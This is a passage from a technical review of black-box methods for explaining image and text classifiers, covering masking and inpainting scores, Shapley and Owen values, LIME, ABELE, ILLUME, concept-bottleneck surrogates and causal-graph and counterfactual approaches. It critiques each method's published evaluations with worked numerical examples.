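Hide and Seek did best in every column, but its agreement with the reference was moderate on faces and weak on everyday scenes. The correlation of 0.615 is the average of 0.702 for "attractive" and 0.528 for "male". With only 26 concepts, a correlation of 0.528 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.15 to 0.77. The result also depends on using SigLIP as the encoder, since the best setting with CLIP reached only 0.409 on the same network.

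A bigger problem with the comparison is that the reference scores also come from masking. Hide and Seek and the reference both measure how much covering part of the picture lowers a probability. TCAV measures how the output changes along a direction in the network's activations, so it could measure this perfectly and still correlate poorly with the reference.

Both kinds of mask can also produce the same error, because covering a smile covers any lipstick too. If a classifier responded only to lipstick, the hand-drawn mask and the SigLIP patches could agree and still be wrong, both giving "smiling" a high score. Heat maps are ambiguous in the same way, but they don't label the region with one concept.

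Tokas and colleagues address the circularity objection with an experiment whose reference doesn't involve masking. They added a coloured block, with one colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, a classifier can rely more on the block and less on the real content, so it becomes less accurate on clean images than on images with blocks. A method that tracks this shift should give the real concepts smaller scores overall.

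Hide and Seek's average absolute score correlated with the classifiers' reliance on real content, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant, and no version of the concept bottleneck model had a positive correlation on both data sets. The write-up is inconsistent about the number of block rates, which it gives as 4 in one place and 11 in another, and about the quantity compared, which it gives as both clean accuracy and the accuracy gap. The reported p-values fit 11 rates.

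This answers part of the objection by showing that the scores shrink when a classifier stops using the picture's real content. But the test averages over all the concepts, so it can't show whether the right ones score highest. A method that gave every concept the same score, equal to the classifier's accuracy on clean images, would do very well on this test but be useless for ranking concepts.

Masking also limits which concepts a user can ask about. Tokas and colleagues say that Hide and Seek can't score abstract concepts such as lighting or happiness, because these don't occupy a region that a patch could cover. Age can't be covered by a patch either, so scoring it takes a method that can change the whole face.

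### Gender in image captions

A removal score can use any number the explainer can compute from the output, so the model doesn't have to be a classifier. Tokas and colleagues applied Hide and Seek to ten models that write captions, including GPT-4o, using 10,780 photographs of people with everyday objects. For each caption, they added up the probabilities of words such as "he" and "man" and subtracted those of words such as "she" and "woman". An object's score was the change in this difference when they hid it. The calculation needs the probability of each word, which some interfaces don't return.

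For each model, they then listed the 20 objects, out of 79, that pushed it most towards male words and the 20 that pushed it most towards female words. Neckties were on the male list for nine models and toasters for eight. Cakes were on the female list for seven models but pushed the other three, including GPT-4o, towards male words.

If each model's 20 objects were drawn at random from the 79, one or two objects would still appear on at least six of the ten lists by chance. Bottles, which appear on six lists on the male side, are therefore weak evidence of a shared bias, as are hair dryers, teddy bears, carrots and umbrellas, which appear on six lists on the female side. Ties appear on nine of the ten lists, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, and earlier studies with labelled data found similar trends. But a tie lies on a person's chest, so the patches that hide it probably hide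 part of a shirt or suit too.

### Concepts that nobody listed

Hide and Seek scores only the concepts on the user's list, so an auditor who didn't think to list toasters would get no score for them. In OCCAM, the method of Russo and colleagues, a language model makes the list by naming whatever is visible in each image, and the inpainting model then paints out each item. OCCAM leaves out any item that its segmentation model can't outline. The removal score is the drop in the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted.

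Inpainting leaves a more natural picture than a black patch does. Russo and colleagues checked for visible damage by comparing the original and edited images using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. The distances were small, 0.76 and 1.20 on two data sets, so they conclude that the drops in confidence come from the missing concepts, not artefacts.

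This conclusion is too strong, because the measure describes whole collections and could miss a minority of bad edits. An edit can also look natural but introduce something new. If the inpainting model removes a hat, it may have to generate the hair underneath, and the score for removing the hat then includes the classifier's response to that hair.

In the main test, Russo and colleagues removed concepts from 15,380 images and compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that needs access to the network's internals. Removing a concept lowered a ResNet-50 network's confidence by 47% on average with OCCAM and 44% with CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM.

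A larger drop doesn't mean that an explanation is more accurate, though. A method that outlines larger regions will usually produce larger drops, and the test excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image. Naming the object that the classifier recognises also tends to produce a large drop, since a dog classifier will nearly always lose confidence when the dog disappears.

OCCAM then combines the results from many images by storing every image, class, concept and removal score in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. A user can ask which concepts have the largest average effect on a class, and a language model writes up the answer. In one example about parrots, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" and hardly at all on the beak and the eyes, according to the report. But hiding the parrot also hides its beak and eyes, so the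 small scores for those parts show only that the classifier still recognises the bird when one of them is missing.

For five classes, thirty people and four language models rated how well such reports fitted a set of images. Reports written from the graph averaged 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for reports written from plain summaries of the same results. These ratings measure how well the reports describe the images, but not how well they describe the classifier.

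For each of five image-text models, Russo and colleagues also removed the three concepts with the most influence relative to their size, one after another until all three were gone. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23% after the first removal, 11% after the second and 7% after the third. Removing random regions of equal size would show how much of this fall comes simply from losing parts of the picture.

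### What a removal score misses

Suppose a make-up classifier returns 0.90 if lipstick or eye shadow is visible and 0.30 if neither is. For a face with both, hiding either one alone leaves the score at 0.90. Both concepts therefore get a removal score of 0, although they are the only ones the classifier responds to.

Shapley values avoid this because they also include coalitions in which the other concept is already missing. The first concept the explainer restores adds 0.60 and the second adds nothing, so each concept averages 0.30 across the two orders. The table compares this classifier with two others that also give 0.90 to a face with both concepts and 0.30 to a face with neither.

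| How the concepts combine | Score with lipstick only | Score with eye shadow only | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Their effects add up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both are necessary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so they don't show what would happen if the lipstick disappeared. The removal scores do, but in the first row they suggest that make-up doesn't matter. Reporting both would distinguish the three classifiers.

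Tokas and colleagues appear to have found a real case of the first row. They studied PRUE, a network that marks crop fields using two satellite images of the same place, one from planting time and one from harvest. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in either image alone had almost no effect on the output, but hiding them in both had a large effect. They infer that PRUE has learned that these areas change between seasons. The scores show only that PRUE can do without these areas in one image as long as it has them in the other. Hiding the concept in only one image at a time would have suggested that PRUE ignored it.

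An explainer can catch many such cases by also hiding concepts in pairs. Testing all 325 pairs from a list of 26 concepts is manageable, but testing all 67 million coalitions is not. Hiding pairs would still miss cases where any one of three concepts is enough for the classifier.

### Shapley values over regions

Instead of testing pairs, an explainer can divide the image into a small number of regions and compute Shapley values for those. The result then depends on where the boundaries are. If a boundary splits a phone into two regions, and either region is enough for the classifier to recognise it, the regions share the credit and each looks less important than the whole phone would.

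The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, takes groups of features into account. It averages only over orders in which the explainer restores all the members of one group before moving on to the next. For a feature i in a group of m features, with K groups in total,

φ(i) = Σ Σ [v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S)] / [K × C(K − 1, t) × m × C(m − 1, |S|)]

The first sum runs over every set T of t other groups, with all their members restored, and the second runs over every subset S of the other members of i's group.

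Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 if at least one of lipstick, eye shadow and earrings is visible and 0.30 if none is. For a face with all three, each has a Shapley value of 0.20. If the explainer puts lipstick and eye shadow into a group called "make-up", the group and the earrings get 0.30 each, and the group's two members get 0.15 each. Splitting make-up into more parts would no longer take credit away from the earrings, but the values now depend on the grouping, which the explainer chooses.

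Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, build the groups by first cutting the image into small segments along visible edges. They then repeatedly merge neighbouring segments that get similar classifier scores when each is shown alone, and apply the Owen value to the resulting levels. Grouping greatly reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. Fifty features have about 10¹⁵ coalitions, but if they form two groups, each with five subgroups of five features, the Owen value of one feature needs at most 4,096 evaluations.

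Zhou and colleagues want the groups to be consistent, meaning that if the classifier recognises a dog in a segment, it should also recognise one in any larger region that contains the segment. They prove that merging guarantees this, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores. This isn't always true of a neural network. Two halves of an object may each score low alone and high together, and adding a second object to a region can lower the score for the first.

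The results depended on the measure. On 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, the areas O-Shap highlighted matched the objects' outlines better than standard SHAP's did, scoring 0.34 against 0.28. On a test based on bounding boxes, SHAP scored higher, with 0.61 against 0.47. In both tests, explanations score well when they highlight the object. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would highlight the water and score poorly.

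O-Shap's output is still a heat map, so its regions have no names. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) names its regions automatically. It extracts connected areas that are brighter or darker than a threshold and fills any holes in them. It then gives each shape one of eight size labels, the smallest for shapes that cover less than 1% of the image, and a geometric label such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". The simpler version assigns labels by fixed rules, such as calling a shape elongated if its length is more than 2.5 times its width. Kernel SHAP then scores the shapes, replacing the missing ones with grey, and a template turns the largest scores into a sentence about, say, "a large elongated structure".

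These labels have the same meaning in every image, so users can compare explanations across a data set. But the labels are vague. A large elongated structure might be a snake, a road or an arm, and the user has to look at the picture to find out.

Nested shapes reintroduce a form of redundancy. The image for a coalition shows every pixel that belongs to at least one of its shapes. If the face is one shape and the mouth is a smaller shape inside it, restoring the face also restores the mouth. Suppose the classifier responds only to the mouth, which adds 0.60 to its output. Whichever shape is restored first gets the whole 0.60, so each has a Shapley value of 0.30, and half of the mouth's credit goes to the face.

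Prabhakaran and colleagues tested their explanations by restoring the parts of an image from most to least important and measuring how quickly the classifier's score recovered. They also ran the reverse test, deleting the most important parts first. Their method did best on both tests, on ImageNet and on a set of satellite images. However, it restored and deleted its own shapes, while the other methods used their own pixels or regions. Restoring one shape that covers a third of the image will usually raise the score more than restoring one small patch, even if both methods rank their parts equally well.

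In a study with 43 participants, people who saw only the parts highlighted by MorphoSHAP named the object correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map. In side-by-side comparisons with two other methods, participants chose MorphoSHAP's explanation 60% of the time. The findings about whole classes are less reliable. Rectangles were the leading shape for 46.2% of street signs according to the appendix text, but 10% according to its table.

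### Rewriting text

Removing a concept from a text is harder than painting over an object in an image. If an auditor deletes "she" from a job application, the sentence has a gap that may itself change a language model's output, and a mention of the applicant's women's football team still reveals her gender. The text equivalent of inpainting is to rewrite the passage so that only one concept changes. The effect of the change is the model's output for the new text minus its output for the old one.

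*CEBaB* (2022) turned this into a benchmark for explanations. It pairs restaurant reviews with versions in which people changed one concept. An explanation method does well if its score for the concept is close to the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERTy* that many popular methods often did no better on CEBaB than a naive comparison of reviews with matching concepts. They also say the benchmark is limited because its reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and the rewritten reviews are people's guesses at how the text would have differed.

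LIBERTy replaces the human writers with a language model and a causal diagram. The diagram specifies how concepts affect one another, and the language model writes the text from the concepts' values. To change a concept, Toker and colleagues set it to a new value, update every concept that depends on it and have the language model rewrite the text. They keep the template, the writer's persona and all random influences the same, and they turn off random sampling, so the two texts differ only because of the change. The benchmark has three data sets, on detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

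The measured effect then includes the effects of whatever the changed concept causes, as with age and grey hair in faces. If education affects work experience in the diagram, lowering a candidate's education also shortens their work experience. To test whether the model responds to education itself, an auditor should keep experience fixed, even if the resulting CV is less plausible.

Because many explanation methods don't report their scores as changes in probability, Toker and colleagues also test whether the scores put the effects in the right order. If changing the experience lowers the output by 0.20 and changing the gender lowers it by 0.05, scores of −8 and −1 pass the test, and so do −8 and −7, because the test doesn't check the size of the scores.

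The best methods overall compared the output for the original text with the outputs for similar existing texts, rather than rewriting the original. They found these texts using representations from a model fine-tuned on the same data set. Toker and colleagues still see substantial room for improvement. All of this evidence comes from texts written by a language model, so the ranking of methods could differ on real CVs.

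Toker and colleagues also used the rewritten texts to study the models themselves. Some language models, including GPT-4o, hardly reacted to changes in demographic concepts. The researchers suggest this may be because developers later trained the models against bias.

Without a causal diagram, an explainer can ask a language model to edit a real text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) contains a detailed prompt for identifying what determines a chosen attribute of an answer, improving only that attribute, and checking that the others are unchanged. The prompt is meant to create training data for reward models, which score other models' answers, but an explainer could use a similar prompt to measure the attribute's effect.

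The language model that makes the edit also checks it, so it may miss side effects. It can also change the style of the whole passage. To help control for this, the explainer prompts the model for one version that changes the concept and another that rewords the text but keeps the concept. If the original scores 0.70, the reworded version 0.64 and the changed version 0.58, the 0.12 difference between the original and changed versions overstates the concept's effect. The 0.06 difference between the reworded and changed versions is a better estimate.

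When the model under study is a language model behind an interface, its answer to the same input may vary between queries. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) compares such answers by their meaning instead of word by word, and lists the overhead of taking several samples as its most important limitation. Suppose a model making a yes-or-no decision recommends a candidate in 60% of its answers for the original CV and in 50% of its answers for the edited one. Measuring this difference of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 answers for each version, or 400 queries for one concept in one CV. If the interface returns the probability of each possible answer, two queries are enough.

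## Simpler models fitted to imitate the classifier

Removal scores require new queries for every concept and every input. A surrogate model lets the explainer make most of the queries in advance. The explainer sends the classifier many inputs, describes each one by its latent features, and fits a simple model, the surrogate, to predict the classifier's outputs from those features. The attributions come from the surrogate, for example from the weights of a linear regression. A local surrogate imitates the classifier only near one input, while a global surrogate does so across a whole data set.

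### LIME's weighted objective

The best-known local surrogate is LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an input by a list of readable components, such as the words in a review or the patches of a photograph. LIME makes many copies of the input x with random components removed, queries the classifier with each copy z, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

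Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), summing over the copies z

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which components remain. The squared error measures how badly g imitates the classifier on a copy. The weight π(z) makes errors count more on copies close to x. It has the same form as Latent SHAP's proximity, with a distance D and a width σ. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For a linear model, LIME allows at most K non-zero weights. It selects the K components with lasso and then fits their weights by least squares.

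The weights also depend on which output the surrogate imitates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME fits a linear model to probabilities, although a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1. Fitting it to logits avoids this, but then the weights no longer describe changes in probability. A rise from 0.50 to 0.58 and one from 0.90 to 0.98 are equal in probability, but the second is about five times as large in logits.

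To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any product review. LIME, which could also list ten words, found more than 90% of the words these classifiers used. Removing words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because a single removal often left the prediction unchanged. The test checks which words LIME lists but not whether their weights are right.

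"Why Should I Trust You?" also reports an experiment with a deliberately trained bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

A surrogate that uses image patches can easily find snow because snow has its own region of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No choice of patches can explain this label, since every patch is sepia, but a surrogate with a latent feature for colour tone could.

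### ABELE

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, object that LIME's copies, with their obscured patches, aren't meaningful images. Their method, ABELE, samples from a latent space instead:

1. The explainer trains an adversarial autoencoder. Besides the encoder and decoder, it has a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the encoder's latent codes from random draws from a chosen distribution. The encoder learns to make this impossible, so that random draws should decode to plausible images.
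2. The encoder converts the user's image into a latent code z. It has four latent features for handwritten digits, eight for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.
3. A genetic algorithm generates codes similar to z. It aims for a mixture of images that receive the same label as the user's image and images that receive a different one. The discriminator filters out implausible codes.
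4. The decoder turns the codes into images, and the classifier labels them.
5. The explainer fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes. The branch that z follows gives a rule, such as "z₁ above 0.3 and z₃ below 1.2". The branches that lead to another label and conflict with the fewest of z's conditions give counterfactual rules.
6. The explainer draws new codes that satisfy the first rule and decodes them into exemplars, which should keep the label. Codes that satisfy a counterfactual rule become counter-exemplars, which should change it.
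7. A heat map shows the median difference, pixel by pixel, between the user's image and the exemplars.

ABELE can explain a classifier that returns only labels. But its latent features have no names, so users can't interpret a rule about z₁ without working out from the images which property it describes. For one handwritten nine, a counter-exemplar had a gap at the top of the loop, and the classifier labelled it a four.

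The exemplars are only as reliable as the tree, because the published procedure checks new codes with the discriminator but doesn't send the finished exemplars back to the classifier. Querying the classifier once per exemplar would check its label.

The heat map is harder to justify because it compares pixels rather than classifier outputs. Guidotti and colleagues interpret areas that the exemplars share with the user's image as areas that must stay the same for the label to hold, but an area may look the same in every exemplar because the decoder rarely changes it.

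Guidotti and colleagues claim that ABELE imitates classifiers better than LIME does. They measured how often each method's surrogate gave the same label as the classifier on inputs sampled near the image. ABELE did better for random forests on all three data sets, but LIME did slightly better for neural networks. ABELE's results varied less in both cases. If each method was scored on its own samples, as the formula for the measure suggests, the comparison also depends on how difficult those samples were.

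The tree learns from decoded images, so the reconstruction gap affects it too. The autoencoder's error on new colour photographs was more than twice its error on its training photographs.

### One global model with individual weights

A local surrogate needs a new sample and a new fit for every explanation. A global linear surrogate needs only one fit, but it gives each feature the same weight for everyone. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, combine the two in a method called ILLUME. A neural network produces a separate matrix W(x) for each input x, which converts the input's m features into k latent features:

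z_r = Σ W_jr(x) x_j, summing over the input features j

A single logistic regression then predicts the classifier's output from the latent features. Its log-odds are β₀ + Σ β_r z_r, with the same β for every input. Substituting the first formula into the second gives each input feature an individual weight:

ψ_j(x) = Σ β_r W_jr(x), summing over the latent features r

Suppose a loan model has two latent features, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −0.5. For one applicant, the matrix gives income a weight of 0.8 in the first latent feature and 0.1 in the second, so income's individual weight is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. For another applicant, the logistic regression is the same but the two matrix entries are 0.1 and 0.4, so income's individual weight is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

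The neural network learns to place two inputs close together in the latent space if their features are similar and the classifier gives them similar outputs. A further penalty keeps W(x) nearly constant when x changes slightly. Without it, the weights could be misleading, because they could differ from the rate at which z changes with x. For example, with one feature and W(x) = x, z = W(x)x = x². At x = 3 the weight is 3, but z rises at a rate of 6.

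Unlike the other methods, ILLUME converts the scores from its latent space back to the original features. It is designed for tables whose columns already have a meaning. Using it for faces would first require an encoder that turns each photograph into a row of concept scores.

When the surrogate and the classifier label an input differently, ILLUME finds the nearest input in the latent space to which both models assign the classifier's label, and reports that input's explanation instead. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity". The explanation's label always matches the classifier's, but the reasons may belong to a different case, such as another applicant's rejection.

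The weights were tested on synthetic classifiers with known correct explanations. The table shows the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the correct ones. The second column shows how accurately ILLUME's surrogate predicted the labels.

| Features (relevant + irrelevant) | Surrogate's accuracy | ILLUME | LIME | SHAP | Ordinary logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 87.6% | 0.588 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
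| 8 + 0 | 79.9% | 0.476 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.217 |
| 16 + 0 | 78.6% | 0.181 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| 16 + 16 | 77.5% | 0.133 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.092 |
| 16 + 48 | 73.3% | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.080 |

ILLUME beat LIME and SHAP in every row, but with 64 features it did no better than logistic regression. More worryingly, accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.6% between the second and third rows, while similarity to the correct explanation fell from 0.476 to 0.181. So a surrogate can imitate a classifier about equally well but explain it much worse.

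The form of the surrogate matters too. ILLUME can use a decision tree instead of a logistic regression and convert the tree's branches into rules about the original features. On synthetic decision-tree classifiers, an ordinary tree fitted to the original features gave the most accurate rules overall. An explainer can choose a surrogate to match the classifier only if they know the classifier's form.

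Piaggesi and colleagues measured whether inputs with similar classifier outputs received similar explanations on 18 real data sets, where no correct explanations were available. ILLUME averaged 0.641, SHAP 0.645 and LIME 0.141. This measure favours ILLUME, whose training pulls inputs with similar outputs together and gives neighbouring inputs similar weights. When the researchers removed the classifier's outputs from that training, ILLUME's score fell to 0.380. The measure also penalises correct explanations when a classifier rejects two applicants for different reasons.

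### Concept bottlenecks

For photographs, a surrogate can use named concepts directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trains a network to predict human-specified concepts and then to predict the label from those concepts alone. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts an existing network into such a model. The concepts can come from another data set or from text descriptions, so the original training images don't need concept labels.

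To use this design as a surrogate with only query access, the explainer runs a separate encoder, such as CLIP, on a large set of photographs. Comparing each photograph with a vector for each concept gives the concept scores c₁ to c_n. The explainer also queries the classifier with every photograph and fits a linear layer to its outputs:

g(c) = b + Σ w_i c_i, summing over the concepts i

The weight w_i is the global attribution of concept i. Its size depends on the scale of the concept scores. If "smiling" has a weight of 5 but its scores typically vary by 0.02, a typical change moves g by 0.10. If "hat" has a weight of 1 but its scores typically vary by 0.20, a typical change moves g by 0.20, twice as much. The explainer therefore needs to standardise the scores before ranking the concepts by weight.

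The linear layer must also imitate the classifier rather than predict the correct answers. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a post-hoc bottleneck whose last layer is trained to predict the labels in the data set. That can produce a useful, readable classifier, but it can't reveal another classifier's mistakes. If a face classifier wrongly gives lower scores to everyone with glasses, a model fitted to correct labels would give glasses no weight.

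A surrogate with a linear layer can explain individual images, although Tokas and colleagues describe these surrogates as unable to do so. Chen and colleagues' formula for linear models, weight times distance from the mean, gives the surrogate's own Shapley values for any photograph. The surrogate's main limitation is that each concept has the same weight for every photograph, so a smile that matters only for young faces would receive one average weight for everybody.

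The concept scores can also be wrong. Tokas and colleagues inspected Broden, a collection of concept images distributed with the code for post-hoc bottlenecks, and excluded 27 of its 170 concepts, including "clock", "mouth" and "eye", because the images were mislabelled. Even accurately predicting a concept from a photograph doesn't show that the classifier responds to it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* similarly calls accurate concept prediction necessary but not sufficient for interpreting an existing network, because someone who can predict a concept from the network's activations may still not know how to change that concept alone.

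### A good imitation with the wrong concept

Suppose a classifier returns 0.70 for "business portrait" if a photograph shows a necktie and 0.30 if it doesn't, and labels the photograph accordingly. It ignores jackets, but most people with a tie also wear one. A surrogate that looks only at jackets would give these labels for 1,000 photographs:

| Photograph shows | Number | Classifier's label | Jacket surrogate's label |
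|---|---|---|---|
| Tie and jacket | 480 | Business | Business |
| Neither | 480 | Not business | Not business |
| Tie only | 20 | Business | Not business |
| Jacket only | 20 | Not business | Business |

The surrogate matches the classifier on 960 photographs, or 96%, with a concept that the classifier never uses.

A fitting procedure could easily select this surrogate. Ties are small, so suppose the encoder gets them wrong in a random 10% of photographs but is always right about jackets. A surrogate based on the encoder's tie score would then match only 90% of the labels. A linear regression on both scores gives the jacket a weight of 0.29 and the tie 0.11, while the correct weights are 0 and 0.40. As with Latent SHAP, more photographs of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the encoder's errors.

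With perfect tie scores, the regression would recover the correct weights. It would fail again if ties were missing from the list of concepts.

### Surrogates that learn a causal graph

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, address missing concepts by fitting a causal graph instead of a regression. Their method requires images with annotated features and the classifier's prediction for each, but no edited images.

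The FCI algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, including the prediction. It removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent when some of the others are held fixed. With accurate tie labels, for example, jackets would not predict the output among people wearing ties, so the link between jacket and output would disappear. FCI then works out the directions of the remaining links from the pattern of independences and the fact that a prediction can't cause the contents of an image.

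An arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature causes the prediction, directly or through other variables. A double-headed arrow means something unmeasured influences both the feature and the prediction, and the feature isn't a cause of the prediction. An arrow with a circle at its tail leaves both possibilities open.

Sani and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of bars, circles and triangles. Their classifier responded only to vertical and horizontal bars, and pictures with a horizontal bar were more likely to contain a triangle. When they left horizontal bars off the list of features, FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause and connected triangles to the prediction by a double-headed arrow. This correctly indicated that triangles had no effect and that a relevant feature was missing. An ordinary regression would have attributed part of the prediction to triangles.

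The results on real images are less convincing. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data for a classifier that sorted birds into nine groups. They list size, eye colour and bill shape among the most stable possible causes in the text, but wing shape and wing pattern as the most stable in the caption of an example graph.

For a pneumonia classifier, FCI picked out fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse and infiltration, all of which doctors associate with pneumonia. But the 119 comparison X-rays came from patients whose reports listed no findings. Any finding therefore occurred only in the pneumonia group, which makes it hard to tell whether the classifier was responding to that finding or to some other difference between the groups.

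A causal graph also gives no effect sizes, so it can't rank two causes, and it is vulnerable to encoder errors. If the encoder misreads one tie in ten, jackets still predict the output after FCI holds the tie score fixed, so the graph would keep both ties and jackets as possible causes. This result is less informative than the regression, but it doesn't attribute most of the effect to the jacket.

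### Testing a surrogate on new inputs

Piaggesi and colleagues argue that local surrogates are impractical for large numbers of explanations because each explanation needs its own fit, whereas a global surrogate can be reused. Once a global surrogate is fitted, the explainer can also try any combination of concepts on it with little extra computation, including combinations for which no photograph exists.

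Fitting a surrogate can require many images and a lot of computation. In tests by Tokas and colleagues, one concept-bottleneck surrogate was trained on 162,770 CelebA photographs. The version with SigLIP took 392 seconds of computation for each new classifier on a fast graphics processor, even with the images already encoded, compared with six seconds for Hide and Seek. For a classifier behind a paid interface, the number of queries would matter more than the computing time.

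The second part of the defence is that a surrogate makes testable predictions. It predicts what the classifier will do with a new photograph, which a list of attributions alone doesn't. The explainer can therefore set aside some photographs during fitting and compare the two models on them afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest estimating how well LIME's model fits its samples and showing this estimate to the user.

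If the surrogate often disagrees with the classifier on new photographs, that is a good reason to reject its weights as an explanation. High agreement shows that the surrogate can predict the classifier's outputs for photographs of that kind. With 1,000 new photographs and 96% agreement, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. The explainer should still compare the agreement rate with that of a trivial rule, because if a classifier approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time.

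A surrogate can agree with the classifier without using the same concepts. The jacket surrogate would match the classifier on about 96% of any new sample with the same mix of ties and jackets. Only photographs that show a tie or a jacket without the other can reveal the difference, because the surrogate gets all of them wrong.

The explainer can't rely on the encoder to find photographs that show a tie or a jacket but not both. The encoder would report only one of the two in about 132 of the 1,000 photographs. It would be wrong about the tie in 96 of these, and the jacket surrogate would match the classifier on all 96. The surrogate would therefore agree with the classifier on 73% of the selected photographs, which looks like a moderate weakness. If a person checked the 132 photographs and kept the 36 that really show only one of the two, the agreement would be zero.

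## Searching for latent directions that change the decision

In the jacket example, someone had listed ties as a property, and the surrogate failed because the encoder misread them. When nobody has listed the property that a classifier responds to, an explainer can start from the classifier's output and search the latent space for changes that affect it. The search produces a latent direction, a combination of latent features that the explainer changes together, and a person then has to work out what it means.

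### Counterfactuals and the paths to them

The search usually aims at a counterfactual input, a version of the photograph that changes the classifier's decision while altering as little else as possible. If a face scores 0.71 for "attractive", its counterfactual might be the same face with a neutral expression and a score of 0.45. To find one, the explainer minimises

L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ s(x, x̃)

where f(x̃) is the score to lower, s measures how different the two images look to a person, and λ sets the balance between the two.

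A counterfactual usually differs from the photograph in several latent features, and the drop in the score doesn't show how much each one contributed. The explainer can divide up the drop by following the straight path from the photograph's latent code z to the counterfactual's code z′. With F(z) = f(dec(z)), the attribution of latent feature i is

A(i) = (z_i − z′_i) × average of ∂F/∂z_i along the path

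The derivative ∂F/∂z_i is the rate at which the score changes when only feature i changes. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for differentiable models, uses these derivatives to attribute the score to latent features. The attributions add up to F(z) − F(z′).

Suppose the score equals 0.90 × smile × youth. Both features are 1 in the photograph, and the counterfactual lowers the smile to 0 and youth to 0.5. The score falls from 0.90 to 0. Youth averages 0.75 along the path, so the smile's attribution is 1 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675. The smile averages 0.5, so youth's attribution is 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.225. A different path to the same counterfactual can divide the 0.90 differently. If the explainer removed the smile first, the smile's attribution would be the full 0.90.

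With query access, the explainer can estimate these derivatives from extra queries. Ten latent features and 50 points along the path require about 550 queries in total.

### Training latent factors to influence the output

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a latent space in which a few features control the classifier's output. They divide the latent features into two groups, α and β, and train an image generator g to maximise

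C(α, Y) + λ D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

C is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output Y, which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. D measures how closely the generated images resemble real data. Mutual information normally measures association, but here it measures causal influence because the generator treats all the latent features as independent, so the causal interpretation depends on that assumption being sound.

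The balance between the two terms, set by λ, affects which features the training finds. In one artificial example, the classifier gave a high score only if two conditions held. With a small λ, both features in α pointed in nearly the same direction, the one that satisfied both conditions. A larger λ made their directions differ more, because two similar features can't represent the data well.

Mutual information also ranks features differently from a count of changed decisions. Suppose a feature has two equally likely values and the decision threshold is 0.50. If the classifier returns 0.60 for one value and 0.40 for the other, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, although changing the feature reverses every decision. If it instead returns 0.95 and 0.55, the mutual information rises to 0.17 bits, but no decision changes.

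For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, changing the single feature in α turned one digit into the other. Changing the seven features in β altered properties such as thickness and slant without affecting the decision. In a second test, on pictures of clothing, setting a feature in α to a random value clearly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to a feature in β had little effect.

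The method needs more than query access, although the paper's title includes the term "black-box". O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume that the classifier supplies gradients as well as probabilities, because training has to determine how each change to the generator would affect the classifier's output. Someone with only query access could still estimate the mutual information for each latent feature of a finished generator, but couldn't train the features to suit the classifier in this way.

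### Global directions from one photograph

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, avoid the need for gradients by leaving the generator alone. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image by a semantic code of about 512 numbers and a much larger noise code for details such as earrings and single strands of hair. They keep the noise code fixed and search the semantic code:

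1. The explainer encodes one photograph and makes many copies of its semantic code, each with a random change of length up to 4.
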